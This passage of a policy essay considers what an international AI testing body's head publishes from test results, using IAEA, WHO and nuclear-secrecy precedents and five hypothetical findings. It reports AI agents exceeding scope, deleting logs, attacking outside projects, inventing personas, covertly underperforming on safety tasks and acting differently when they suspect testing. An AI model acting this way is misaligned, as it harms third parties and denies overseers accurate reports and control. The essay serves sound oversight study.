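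Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thought existing institutions often deal with the problem. For instance, a researcher who wrongly promotes a drug does little damage because later trials will reveal the mistake. He was more worried about new technologies, poorly regulated fields and unlikely disasters that a society has little experience of, and he thought future AI fit all three descriptions.

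His distinction helps decide which parts of a finding one overly optimistic official should not be able to publish alone. The technical body can correct a mistaken headline the next day, with some damage to its reputation. But nobody can withdraw a working attack method once people have copied it, so publishing one should require more than a single official's decision.

### ElBaradei and the annex on Iran

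Two heads of the IAEA made opposite decisions about much of the same evidence on Iran. In summer 2005, the United States briefed the agency on laptop documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear weapon. Iran said the documents were fake.

By 2009 some of the agency's experts had written a confidential analysis of these and other materials. Governments including the United States, France and Israel accused ElBaradei of withholding it. According to IPS's *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009), they wanted him to annex it to his next report.

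ElBaradei did not attach it. The Associated Press obtained a copy in September, and Deccan Herald published the news agency's account. The experts had concluded that Iran knew enough to design and build a workable atomic bomb and had probably tested the kind of explosives used to detonate one.

ElBaradei's *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* (2009) called the accusations "politically motivated and totally baseless". He said the Board had received all the information that the agency had critically assessed by its usual procedures. Both sides could have been telling the truth, because the analysis contained conclusions the agency had not adopted. After the leak, the IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009) repeated that the agency had "no concrete proof" of an Iranian weapons programme, past or present.

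ElBaradei gave his reasons in an interview with Varadarajan (2009), an Indian journalist. He said there was "a major question of authenticity" about the documents, so the agency was not judging whether Iran had ever done the work. Western intelligence agencies also disagreed. The Americans thought the work had stopped in 2003, while others thought it had continued. ElBaradei had asked the governments that supplied the documents to let him show Iran more of them, so that it could respond.

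ElBaradei had good reason to worry about forgeries. In March 2003 he had told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. *Uncovering Nuclear Deception*, Adler's review of ElBaradei's memoir, describes ElBaradei's belief that dialogue stops the spread of nuclear weapons better than force. A critic could argue that this belief made him too slow to publish bad news about Iran.

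The Heritage Foundation's *IAEA's ElBaradei Turns a Blind Eye to Iran's Nuclear Program* made roughly that argument, accusing him of a record of playing down Iran's violations. But the agency's own staff disagreed about the documents. IPS reported that Olli Heinonen, who ran the inspections department, led those who supported them, while others doubted they were genuine. ElBaradei was therefore choosing between two groups of experts rather than overruling a united staff.

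### Amano publishes the evidence

Yukiya Amano took over in December 2009. His first report on Iran put much more emphasis on the country's failure to cooperate, according to the Iran Times. In November 2011 he sent the Board a report with an annex on Iran's suspected weapons work. The report leaked the same day, and the Board made it public ten days later.

In the annex, the agency concluded that Iran had run an organised programme of work relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might have continued. Amano considered the information credible overall because it came from more than ten countries and the agency's own inquiries, and the sources were consistent. He later said in an interview that it was his responsibility to alert the world.

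Iran's ambassador called the report "unbalanced, unprofessional and politically motivated", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report says Iran nuclear weapons work continued til 2009*. Another Iranian response, posted on the research website Iran Watch as *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, complained that Amano had merely recycled the laptop documents and that the United States had refused to let independent experts examine them.

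Others questioned his independence. In a leaked cable from 2009, an American diplomat reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on important decisions. Common Dreams' *Do Iran's Objections to the IAEA Report Deserve Consideration?* (2011) cited the cable and claimed that Amano had promised to support Washington on Iran in return for help in getting the job. The cable is embarrassing and shows what a powerful government looks for in a candidate, but it does not prove a bargain.

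One critic, writing for the Swedish arms and conflict institute SIPRI, had been on the IAEA's Iraq team in 2003. He thought Amano's evidence was "sketchy", but he also felt partly responsible for the Iraq war because he had known facts he was not allowed to discuss. His experience supports publishing evidence that weakens the case for an attack as readily as evidence that strengthens it.

After the report, the Board voted 32 to 2 for a resolution expressing "deep and increasing concern". The European Union cited the agency's findings when it prepared new sanctions, and agreed in January 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil. Iran and six world powers reached a deal in July 2015 that limited Iran's nuclear programme and required the agency to finish its investigation.

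In its final assessment that December, the agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had done some further work up to 2009. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009.

The agency's later assessment supported Amano's view that the evidence deserved attention and ElBaradei's view that it did not show an active programme to build a bomb. But the agency was judging its own earlier work. LobeLog's *IAEA*, an opinion article, called the final assessment more political than technical and argued that it was designed partly to deflect criticism of the 2011 report.

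Either director could have taken a middle course by publishing the main allegations along with the doubts about them. He could have listed which documents the agency had authenticated, which it had not, and where its own experts disagreed. Readers would then have relied less on leaks from one side.

### The report and the airstrikes of 2025

Under Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA sent the Board another critical report on 31 May 2025. It concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites as part of an organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also described Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later.

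Iranian officials accused Grossi of preparing the way for the attacks. The timing makes the accusation understandable, but it does not show that the report caused the attacks. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, six months before the report. Both attacking countries also had their own intelligence. Grossi said afterwards that his agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

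The report could still have made the attacks easier to defend in public. That effect is very hard to separate from a military decision that governments had already made, and nobody outside those governments has the evidence to do it. Publication did not protect the agency's access either. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, blaming both the attacks and the agency's conduct.

Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for Article XII of the draft agreement, which permits force against illegal AI projects. A published test result from an international body could be part of the "credible evidence" a state would need.

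Article XIII covers tests of models trained within the legal limits, so a dangerous result would not by itself show a violation. But if a model performed far better than others trained with the same amount of computation, another state might conclude that the developer had lied about the training. Article II treats unauthorised training that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for, so that state could use the test result to argue for an airstrike.

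The other Parties promise not to retaliate against a "measured" use of force under Article XII. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. The Director-General therefore could not rely on this review to prevent misuse of her findings.

She would have a strong reason to withhold an ambiguous result, as ElBaradei did. But if she stays silent, a state that sees only leaks may assume the worst. A safer approach would be to publish the result with alternative explanations, state plainly whether it shows a violation, and say what inspection would settle the matter.

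### The WHO and two coronaviruses

The WHO has also had both a bold director and a cautious one. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, led it in 2003. SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, had been spreading in southern China since November 2002, and the Chinese government had revealed little about it.

The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003. On 2 April it advised people to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong province, and three weeks later it added Beijing and Toronto. Brundtland also said publicly that China should have accepted outside help sooner. No treaty expressly gave her these powers, because the health regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. By July the WHO had declared the outbreak contained, after about 8,000 cases and nearly 800 deaths.

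Her approach had costs. Canada protested that the outbreak in Toronto was already under control and that the travel advice would do needless economic damage. The WHO lifted the advice after a week. In late May, however, Toronto discovered a second cluster of cases, so Canada had been too optimistic.

Brundtland had already announced in August 2002 that she would not seek a second term, so she did not need China's or Canada's vote. This removed one obvious reason for caution, though she might have acted the same way as a candidate.

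Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who led the WHO when COVID-19 appeared, was still eligible for another term. The organization learned of an unexplained cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and published its first notice on 5 January. An expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to declare an emergency. Tedros declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again.

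Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus publicly praised China's openness. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported on recordings of internal meetings in which WHO officials complained that China was not giving them enough information. He praised China partly to get more. The head of an international AI body who depended on a developer's help could easily praise the developer for the same reason.

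The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO member states had requested, reported in May 2021. It concluded that the WHO could have declared the COVID-19 emergency by 22 January 2020 and warned countries earlier to assume that the virus spread between people. The panel also blamed the health regulations adopted after SARS for hindering fast action. Those regulations were meant to strengthen the WHO, but they also gave it more procedures to follow.

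The panel found that most governments wasted February waiting to see what would happen, even though the WHO had declared an emergency. Declaring it eight days earlier might have achieved little if governments had ignored that too. A separate committee that reviewed the regulations recommended a lesser alert for events that needed urgent action but did not yet qualify as an emergency.

The two directors were not the only reason for the difference. When Brundtland issued her alert, SARS had already reached hospitals in Vietnam and Hong Kong, where the WHO could get information without relying on mainland China. In early January 2020 almost all the evidence was in Wuhan. The new virus also spread from people without symptoms, which made it much harder to contain.

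The Independent Panel thought the director's job security mattered, and recommended a single seven-year term. It also recommended authority to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval. A single term would suit the technical body too, because it would remove the threat of non-renewal, though not the threats of recall or a smaller budget.

### Checks on the Director-General

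A Director-General can make two opposite mistakes. She can publish something that helps an attacker, or she can suppress a warning that people needed. Most checks make one of these mistakes less likely and the other more likely:

| Check | Mistake it reduces | Mistake it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for every decision | Both, especially when she is careless or has a private motive | Silence, if writing them delays an urgent warning |
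| A small review panel | Both, if the majority decides | Silence, if the panel is slow, and leaks, because more people see the finding |
| A time limit on secrecy | Silence | Release of details that are still dangerous |
| A duty to publish above a threshold | Silence | Release in a case that the rule's authors did not foresee |
| An audit after the fact | Both, if it covers both kinds of decision | Silence, if auditors examine only releases that went wrong |
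| Protection for whistleblowers | Silence | Release by someone who has misjudged the danger |

Requiring the director to give written reasons is the easiest check. ElBaradei's critics might have had less to complain about if he had given the Board a dated explanation of why he distrusted the annex. In an emergency, the director could publish first and write the reasons within a few days.

**A review panel** needs a rule for disagreement. Suppose that the director is wrong 10% of the time and that five panel members, each equally fallible, decide by majority. The panel is then wrong 0.9% of the time, if the members' mistakes are independent. The drafters could combine the two judgements in different ways:

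| Rule | Chance of a wrongful release | Chance of a wrongful silence |
|---|---|---|
| Either the director or the panel can publish | 10.8% | 0.09% |
| Both must agree to publish | 0.09% | 10.8% |
| The panel's decision is final | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The first rule suits headline results, because wrongly withholding a warning is usually worse than wrongly publishing a vague headline. The second suits methods and harmful details. These numbers are too optimistic, because the same staff would probably brief both the director and the panel, who could then make the same mistakes. Giving the panel its own technical adviser would make this less likely.

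The panel would add little if the United States and China chose all its members. Scientific academies in other countries could nominate some members for single terms. The agreement would also have to exempt headline releases from the Council's veto, or either government could still block a warning that the director and the panel both supported.

**A time limit on secrecy** could follow a rule already in the draft, under which the Director-General's emergency changes to the training limits lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. Only secrecy can have such a limit, because publication cannot be undone. The director could keep a headline secret on her own authority for thirty days, then would need the panel's agreement to keep it secret longer. Releasing methods automatically at a deadline would be dangerous, so for methods the deadline should only trigger a fresh review.

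**A duty to publish** above a stated threshold would protect the director as well as the public. She could tell an angry government that she had no choice. Amano and Grossi had no such defence, and critics could treat each of their reports as a political act. A government that could no longer ask her to stay silent might instead ask her to score a model just below the threshold, so the testers should record their score before she sees it.

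Audits come too late to correct the decision under review, but they can influence the next one, as with the Independent Panel's work on COVID-19. Auditors know how events turned out, which makes a reasonable risk look foolish if it went badly. They should judge a decision by what the director knew at the time. They should also examine a random sample of the findings she kept secret, because otherwise she would learn that she can't get into trouble for staying silent.

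### Whistleblowers

If all these checks failed, an employee of the technical body might still reveal a suppressed finding. Article X of the draft agreement bans retaliation against people who report violations or extinction risks and against their families. It also offers those who report asylum and makes it a violation to expose their identities. The September *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It contains nearly identical protections.

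The protections fit an engineer who discovers a secret data centre better than a tester whose director has withheld a result. A director who stays silent breaks no rule in Article XIII, so to qualify for protection the tester would have to argue that the model itself posed a risk of extinction. The ban on retaliation binds the Parties but does not mention the technical body as an employer. International organisations are usually immune from national courts, so a dismissed tester might have nowhere to appeal unless the agreement created or named a tribunal.

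A report is protected only if it goes to the coalition or to a Party. The tester would gain little by telling the United States or China, because both already receive every result under the November text. She could tell the government of a smaller Party, which might publish the result and break a conspiracy of silence between the two powers.

It could also bring back the unilateralist's curse. If testers sent a dangerous method to 100 governments, and each had only a 1% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. The agreement could reduce this risk by also protecting reports to the review panel and requiring the panel to answer within a fixed time. If the panel did not answer in time, the tester could take the headline result, without the method, to any Party or to the press and keep her protection.

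## Five findings put to the test

The five findings below are hypothetical. No testing body has reported any of them, and the descriptions leave out anything an attacker could use. In each case, the Director-General has just read her testers' report. In these scenarios, either she or a review panel can release a headline, but both must agree before the technical body publishes a method.

### A dangerous method for an open-weight model

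Testers try a new way of prompting an open-weight model that people have downloaded two million times. Earlier tests had found little to worry about in biology. With the new prompts, the model gives advice that would save a trained person months of work on a dangerous pathogen. Scher and colleagues had this kind of surprise in mind when they asked the technical body to follow progress in elicitation.

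The developer cannot recall the copies, but companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders more carefully, health ministries can prepare, and other open-weight developers can test their next models before releasing them.

Even the headline could help attackers. If the Director-General names the model, attackers know which one to download. If she says that the testers used only prompts, attackers also learn that they need neither money nor programming skill. She could say instead that some models already in circulation are more dangerous in biology than earlier tests suggested. Attackers would learn much less from that, and health ministries would still know to stop relying on the old results. The records of the testers' attempts contain the prompts, so the evidence has to stay secret along with the method.

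Under the reporting tiers of the Frontier Model Forum, testers may tell trusted networks that a model can be exploited without revealing which model or how. This suits the first stage of a release:

1. **On the first day**, she tells governments and DNA sellers in confidence what kinds of order deserve a closer look.
2. **Over the next few weeks**, her staff offer to run the method on other developers' unreleased models and tell them only the result. The developers find out whether they have a problem without ever holding the method.
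3. **After sixty days**, or earlier if the warning leaks, she publishes the cautious headline.
4. **Once a year**, the panel reviews whether the method is still dangerous. It has no release date.

She could also ask websites to stop offering the model. But people would notice if a popular model disappeared, and that would identify it as clearly as a press release. With two million copies in circulation, she would probably gain too little to justify asking.

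Her answer would change if hobbyists were already trading the same prompts online. Secrecy would then mostly keep the method from defenders, so she should describe it well enough for them to recognise it in use. She should do the same if the method is so obvious that any competent user would soon try it. The Geneva experts objected to redacting the bird flu papers on the same grounds.

### A break-in that a patch can stop

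In the second case, a model that runs only on its developer's computers finds a way into a remote-access program used by forty thousand organisations. The program's maker can fix the flaw and send the fix to customers automatically.

This is the easiest case for staged release, but the test has produced two findings, a flaw that the repair will remove and the model's ability to find such flaws, which will remain. The Director-General should report the flaw privately to the program's maker, set a deadline, and publish the details about a month after the repair. The model's developer can start blocking suspicious requests the same day. The Director-General can announce the general ability at once without naming the program, because a hospital can prepare for more break-ins without knowing about this flaw.

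The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a general ability of this kind in December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached their target in every run they completed. The institute cautioned against reading too much into this because the network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better start than the testers had intended.

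The UK National Cyber Security Centre published advice alongside the result, so defenders could act as soon as they heard the news. The Centre told organisations to take outdated systems offline and to distrust any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Early judgements about a flaw can be wrong. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A director who wants to publish a flaw because it looks harmless should therefore be slow to do so.

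She also has less time to warn people about the general ability than the developer's control of the model suggests, because open-weight models may soon match it. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If she held back the headline finding for ninety days while the developer worked on a repair, she would use up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that lead. This estimate is uncertain because AISI cautioned that its results do not show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in cyber skills.

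If attackers were already using the flaw, the Director-General should tell customers immediately how to protect themselves, even if no repair is available. If the maker had gone out of business and nobody could update the program, a deadline would not pressure anyone to fix it. She should then keep the details of the flaw secret and tell customers to disconnect the program.

### A model that breaks its instructions

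Testers ask a third model to repair a company's payroll program and forbid it to contact outside systems. In six of forty runs, it contacts one anyway and then deletes the log entries recording the contact. Its developer plans to start selling the model in three weeks and asks the Director-General to say nothing until it has retrained the model.

Attackers would learn little from this finding, because deleting a log is an old trick and the model did it without any special prompt. Many other people could use the information, including every company about to give the model access to its computers. The behaviour is also close to the main danger the draft agreement addresses, so the finding passes the extinction test in Article XIII more easily than the first two. The developer would lose sales, but a bad test result is not an industrial secret.

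AISI published several such findings in 2026. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published about a week later, disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

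The institute named the developers and described the behaviour in general terms. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the website where the agents had been active, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. It also admitted its own mistakes. It had deliberately allowed internet access, had not told the agents how they could use it, and had no system for watching the runs as they happened. An alarming result may likewise embarrass a Director-General's own staff, giving her a private reason to agree to the developer's request.

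A second report, on 28 September, contained much more evidence. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. The report included extracts from the model's reasoning and five example test scenarios.

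This evidence was useful to people who run such agents. In the scenarios that had led to the most attacks, Souly and colleagues added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A company can add a similar line to its own instructions, but should not rely on it alone, since it did not prevent every such action.

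Readers also needed the evidence because OpenAI's own announcement seemed to contradict it. The company described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, says OpenAI reported that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. OpenAI described independent testers' contrary findings in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement. Both sets of results could be accurate, since the institute had chosen conditions likely to elicit misbehaviour. Customers need to know those conditions to compare the results.

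The main doubt about the institute's results is whether the models believed that their surroundings were real. Souly and colleagues thought Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation might explain some of its behaviour. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. The institute had published its results in August without waiting to settle this question, and had told readers that it was open.

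Publication did not visibly end the developers' cooperation. Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute on the incident, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and later published its own analysis. Anthropic's polite statement is weak evidence of what it will do next time, however. The commercial damage is also uncertain because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted, some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products.

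In the imagined case, the Director-General should give the developer a few days to correct errors, then publish the headline and most of the evidence before the model goes on sale. She should keep some test situations secret, so developers cannot train a model to behave well only in those.

Suppose, however, that the model deleted its logs whenever it read a certain phrase. An attacker could put the phrase on a web page and wait for other people's agents to read it. Because the finding would then contain a usable method, the developer should get time to fix the problem before the international body publishes the phrase.

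### A cheaper way to train

In the fourth case, testers find that a legally trained model is far more capable than its declared computation should allow. The developer has discovered a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computation. The draft agreement bans most such research, but Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may be impossible to stop.

The thresholds are now too high, because 10²⁴ FLOP can produce a model that used to take 10²⁵. The limit on unmonitored chips is also too high. With the new method, sixteen H100 chips could match 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training in 73 days instead of about two years. To bring the time back up to two years, the technical body would have to lower the limit from sixteen chips to one or two. Scher and colleagues think even clusters of just under a hundred chips could be quite difficult to find.

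The Director-General cannot keep the new thresholds secret, because nobody can obey a limit they don't know about. But if she cuts the upper threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, every laboratory can infer that somebody has found a tenfold saving in compute. Researchers search harder once they know that something is possible, and a name or a hint about the technique might be enough for a good team to work out the rest. The warning therefore gives away much of what a team needs to reproduce the saving, unlike in the biological case, where she could write a headline that revealed little.

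American law has dealt with a similar problem since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. This applies even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

In 1979 the government used the rule against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a public debate about nuclear weapons. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to print Morland's article. Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought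 it might help a medium-sized country build one faster.

The order failed within six months. On 16 September a newspaper in the same city published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. The appeals court never ruled on whether the order was constitutional.

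The government went to court to suppress Morland's account, which told the world that the account was close to the truth. A Director-General who banned all discussion of one named training technique would make the same mistake. The case also shows that an outsider can sometimes reconstruct a secret, so she should expect secrecy to delay others, and use that time to find more of the unmonitored chips.

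The two cases differ in how hard the materials are to get. Someone who read Morland's article still needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely, while someone with the training recipe would need about $500,000 worth of chips, which the agreement leaves unmonitored. Secrecy therefore matters more for the AI recipe, at least until the agreement lowers its limit on unmonitored chips.

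The Director-General should use her emergency power to lower the thresholds immediately, and give no reason beyond "recent test results". This would attract less attention if the technical body already lowered them on a schedule. The computation needed for a given capability has been falling by roughly a factor of three each year. If the scheduled yearly reductions matched that rate, she could bring two forward at once, lowering the thresholds by a factor of nine, and outsiders could not tell whether she was reacting to a training method, a new way of prompting old models, or general caution. An independent reviewer could confirm that she had a good reason.

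She could not keep the method from the United States and China, because the November text entitles them to everything the technical body learns. The drafters could make an exception for training methods and let a few experts from each country read them on the technical body's premises. This would slow the spread of the methods, but the experts would still remember what they read.

If several groups had already published similar methods, she should explain the change openly, because inspectors everywhere would need to recognise the technique. If the saving were only a few per cent, she could leave the thresholds unchanged and announce nothing.

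### A test that finds nothing

In the last case, testers study a new model for three weeks and conclude that it gives a beginner no real help with chemical weapons. The developer would want this published, and attackers seem to learn nothing from it.

Some experts in the Frontier Model Forum's discussions want more openness about such results, and they have a good case. A test that finds no danger is only as convincing as the effort behind it, so an all-clear should be backed by a full account of what the testers tried, including the tools, the number of attempts, and whether they had trained the model to stop refusing.

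The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the usual 95% confidence level. The last column below gives the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts at that rate.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in twenty attempts |
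|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

So a model could withstand ten attempts and still be almost certain to help a persistent attacker. Even the last row holds only if the attacker has no better prompts or tools than the testers, so a thousand failures with weak elicitation may be very little evidence that the model is safe.

A model may also do worse than it could. Researchers at OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities work. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in the safety version and about 16% in the other. When the researchers noticed the same problem in ordinary work, the model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do badly. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi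 quotes, saw no evidence of a strategy and thought the model might find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. These tasks did not test for dangerous capabilities, but a model that reacted this way to questions about chemical weapons would get a reassuringly low score, and might do better for someone who disguised the request.

An all-clear also goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, but Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, did. Testers can also miss a danger because nobody has thought of it. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI called the search for entirely new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

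The Director-General should publish the result promptly, but word it as "we did not find" rather than "the model cannot". She should describe the testers' effort in detail and give the statement an expiry date, perhaps in six months. She should keep the test questions secret so that she can reuse them. She should also keep secret any technique that has drawn dangerous help from a different model, because it might work on this developer's next model.

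If the testers had been unable to stop the model from refusing, she should call the result inconclusive. If the model had completed four of the five steps that worried the testers, she should treat the finding as an early warning and restrict the method, as she did in the first case.

### Where two directors would differ

A different criterion settles each case, and each leaves something for careful people to dispute:

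| Finding | What settled it | What two directors could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Biological method | What attackers would gain, with no repair available | Whether to publish even a vague headline |
| Break-in | Who can act, since the maker can repair the flaw | Whether to announce the model's general skill before the repair |
| Broken instructions | Attackers gain little, while many users can protect themselves | Whether to name the developer if other companies' models do the same |
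| Cheaper training | What the headline itself gives away | Whether to lower the thresholds without saying why |
| Nothing found | How sure the finding is | How much of the elicitation to describe |

More information would narrow some of these disputes. Two directors may disagree about the biological headline only because they expect different numbers of DNA sellers to respond to a confidential warning. They could send the warning, count the sellers that improve their checks within sixty days, and publish if too few do.

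The dispute about training thresholds is harder to resolve, because two directors could agree on every fact about the method and still decide differently. One might refuse to give the public an incomplete explanation for a rule that shuts down lawful projects, because people will stop trusting a technical body that does this. The other might accept that loss of trust to keep a dangerous method secret for another year.
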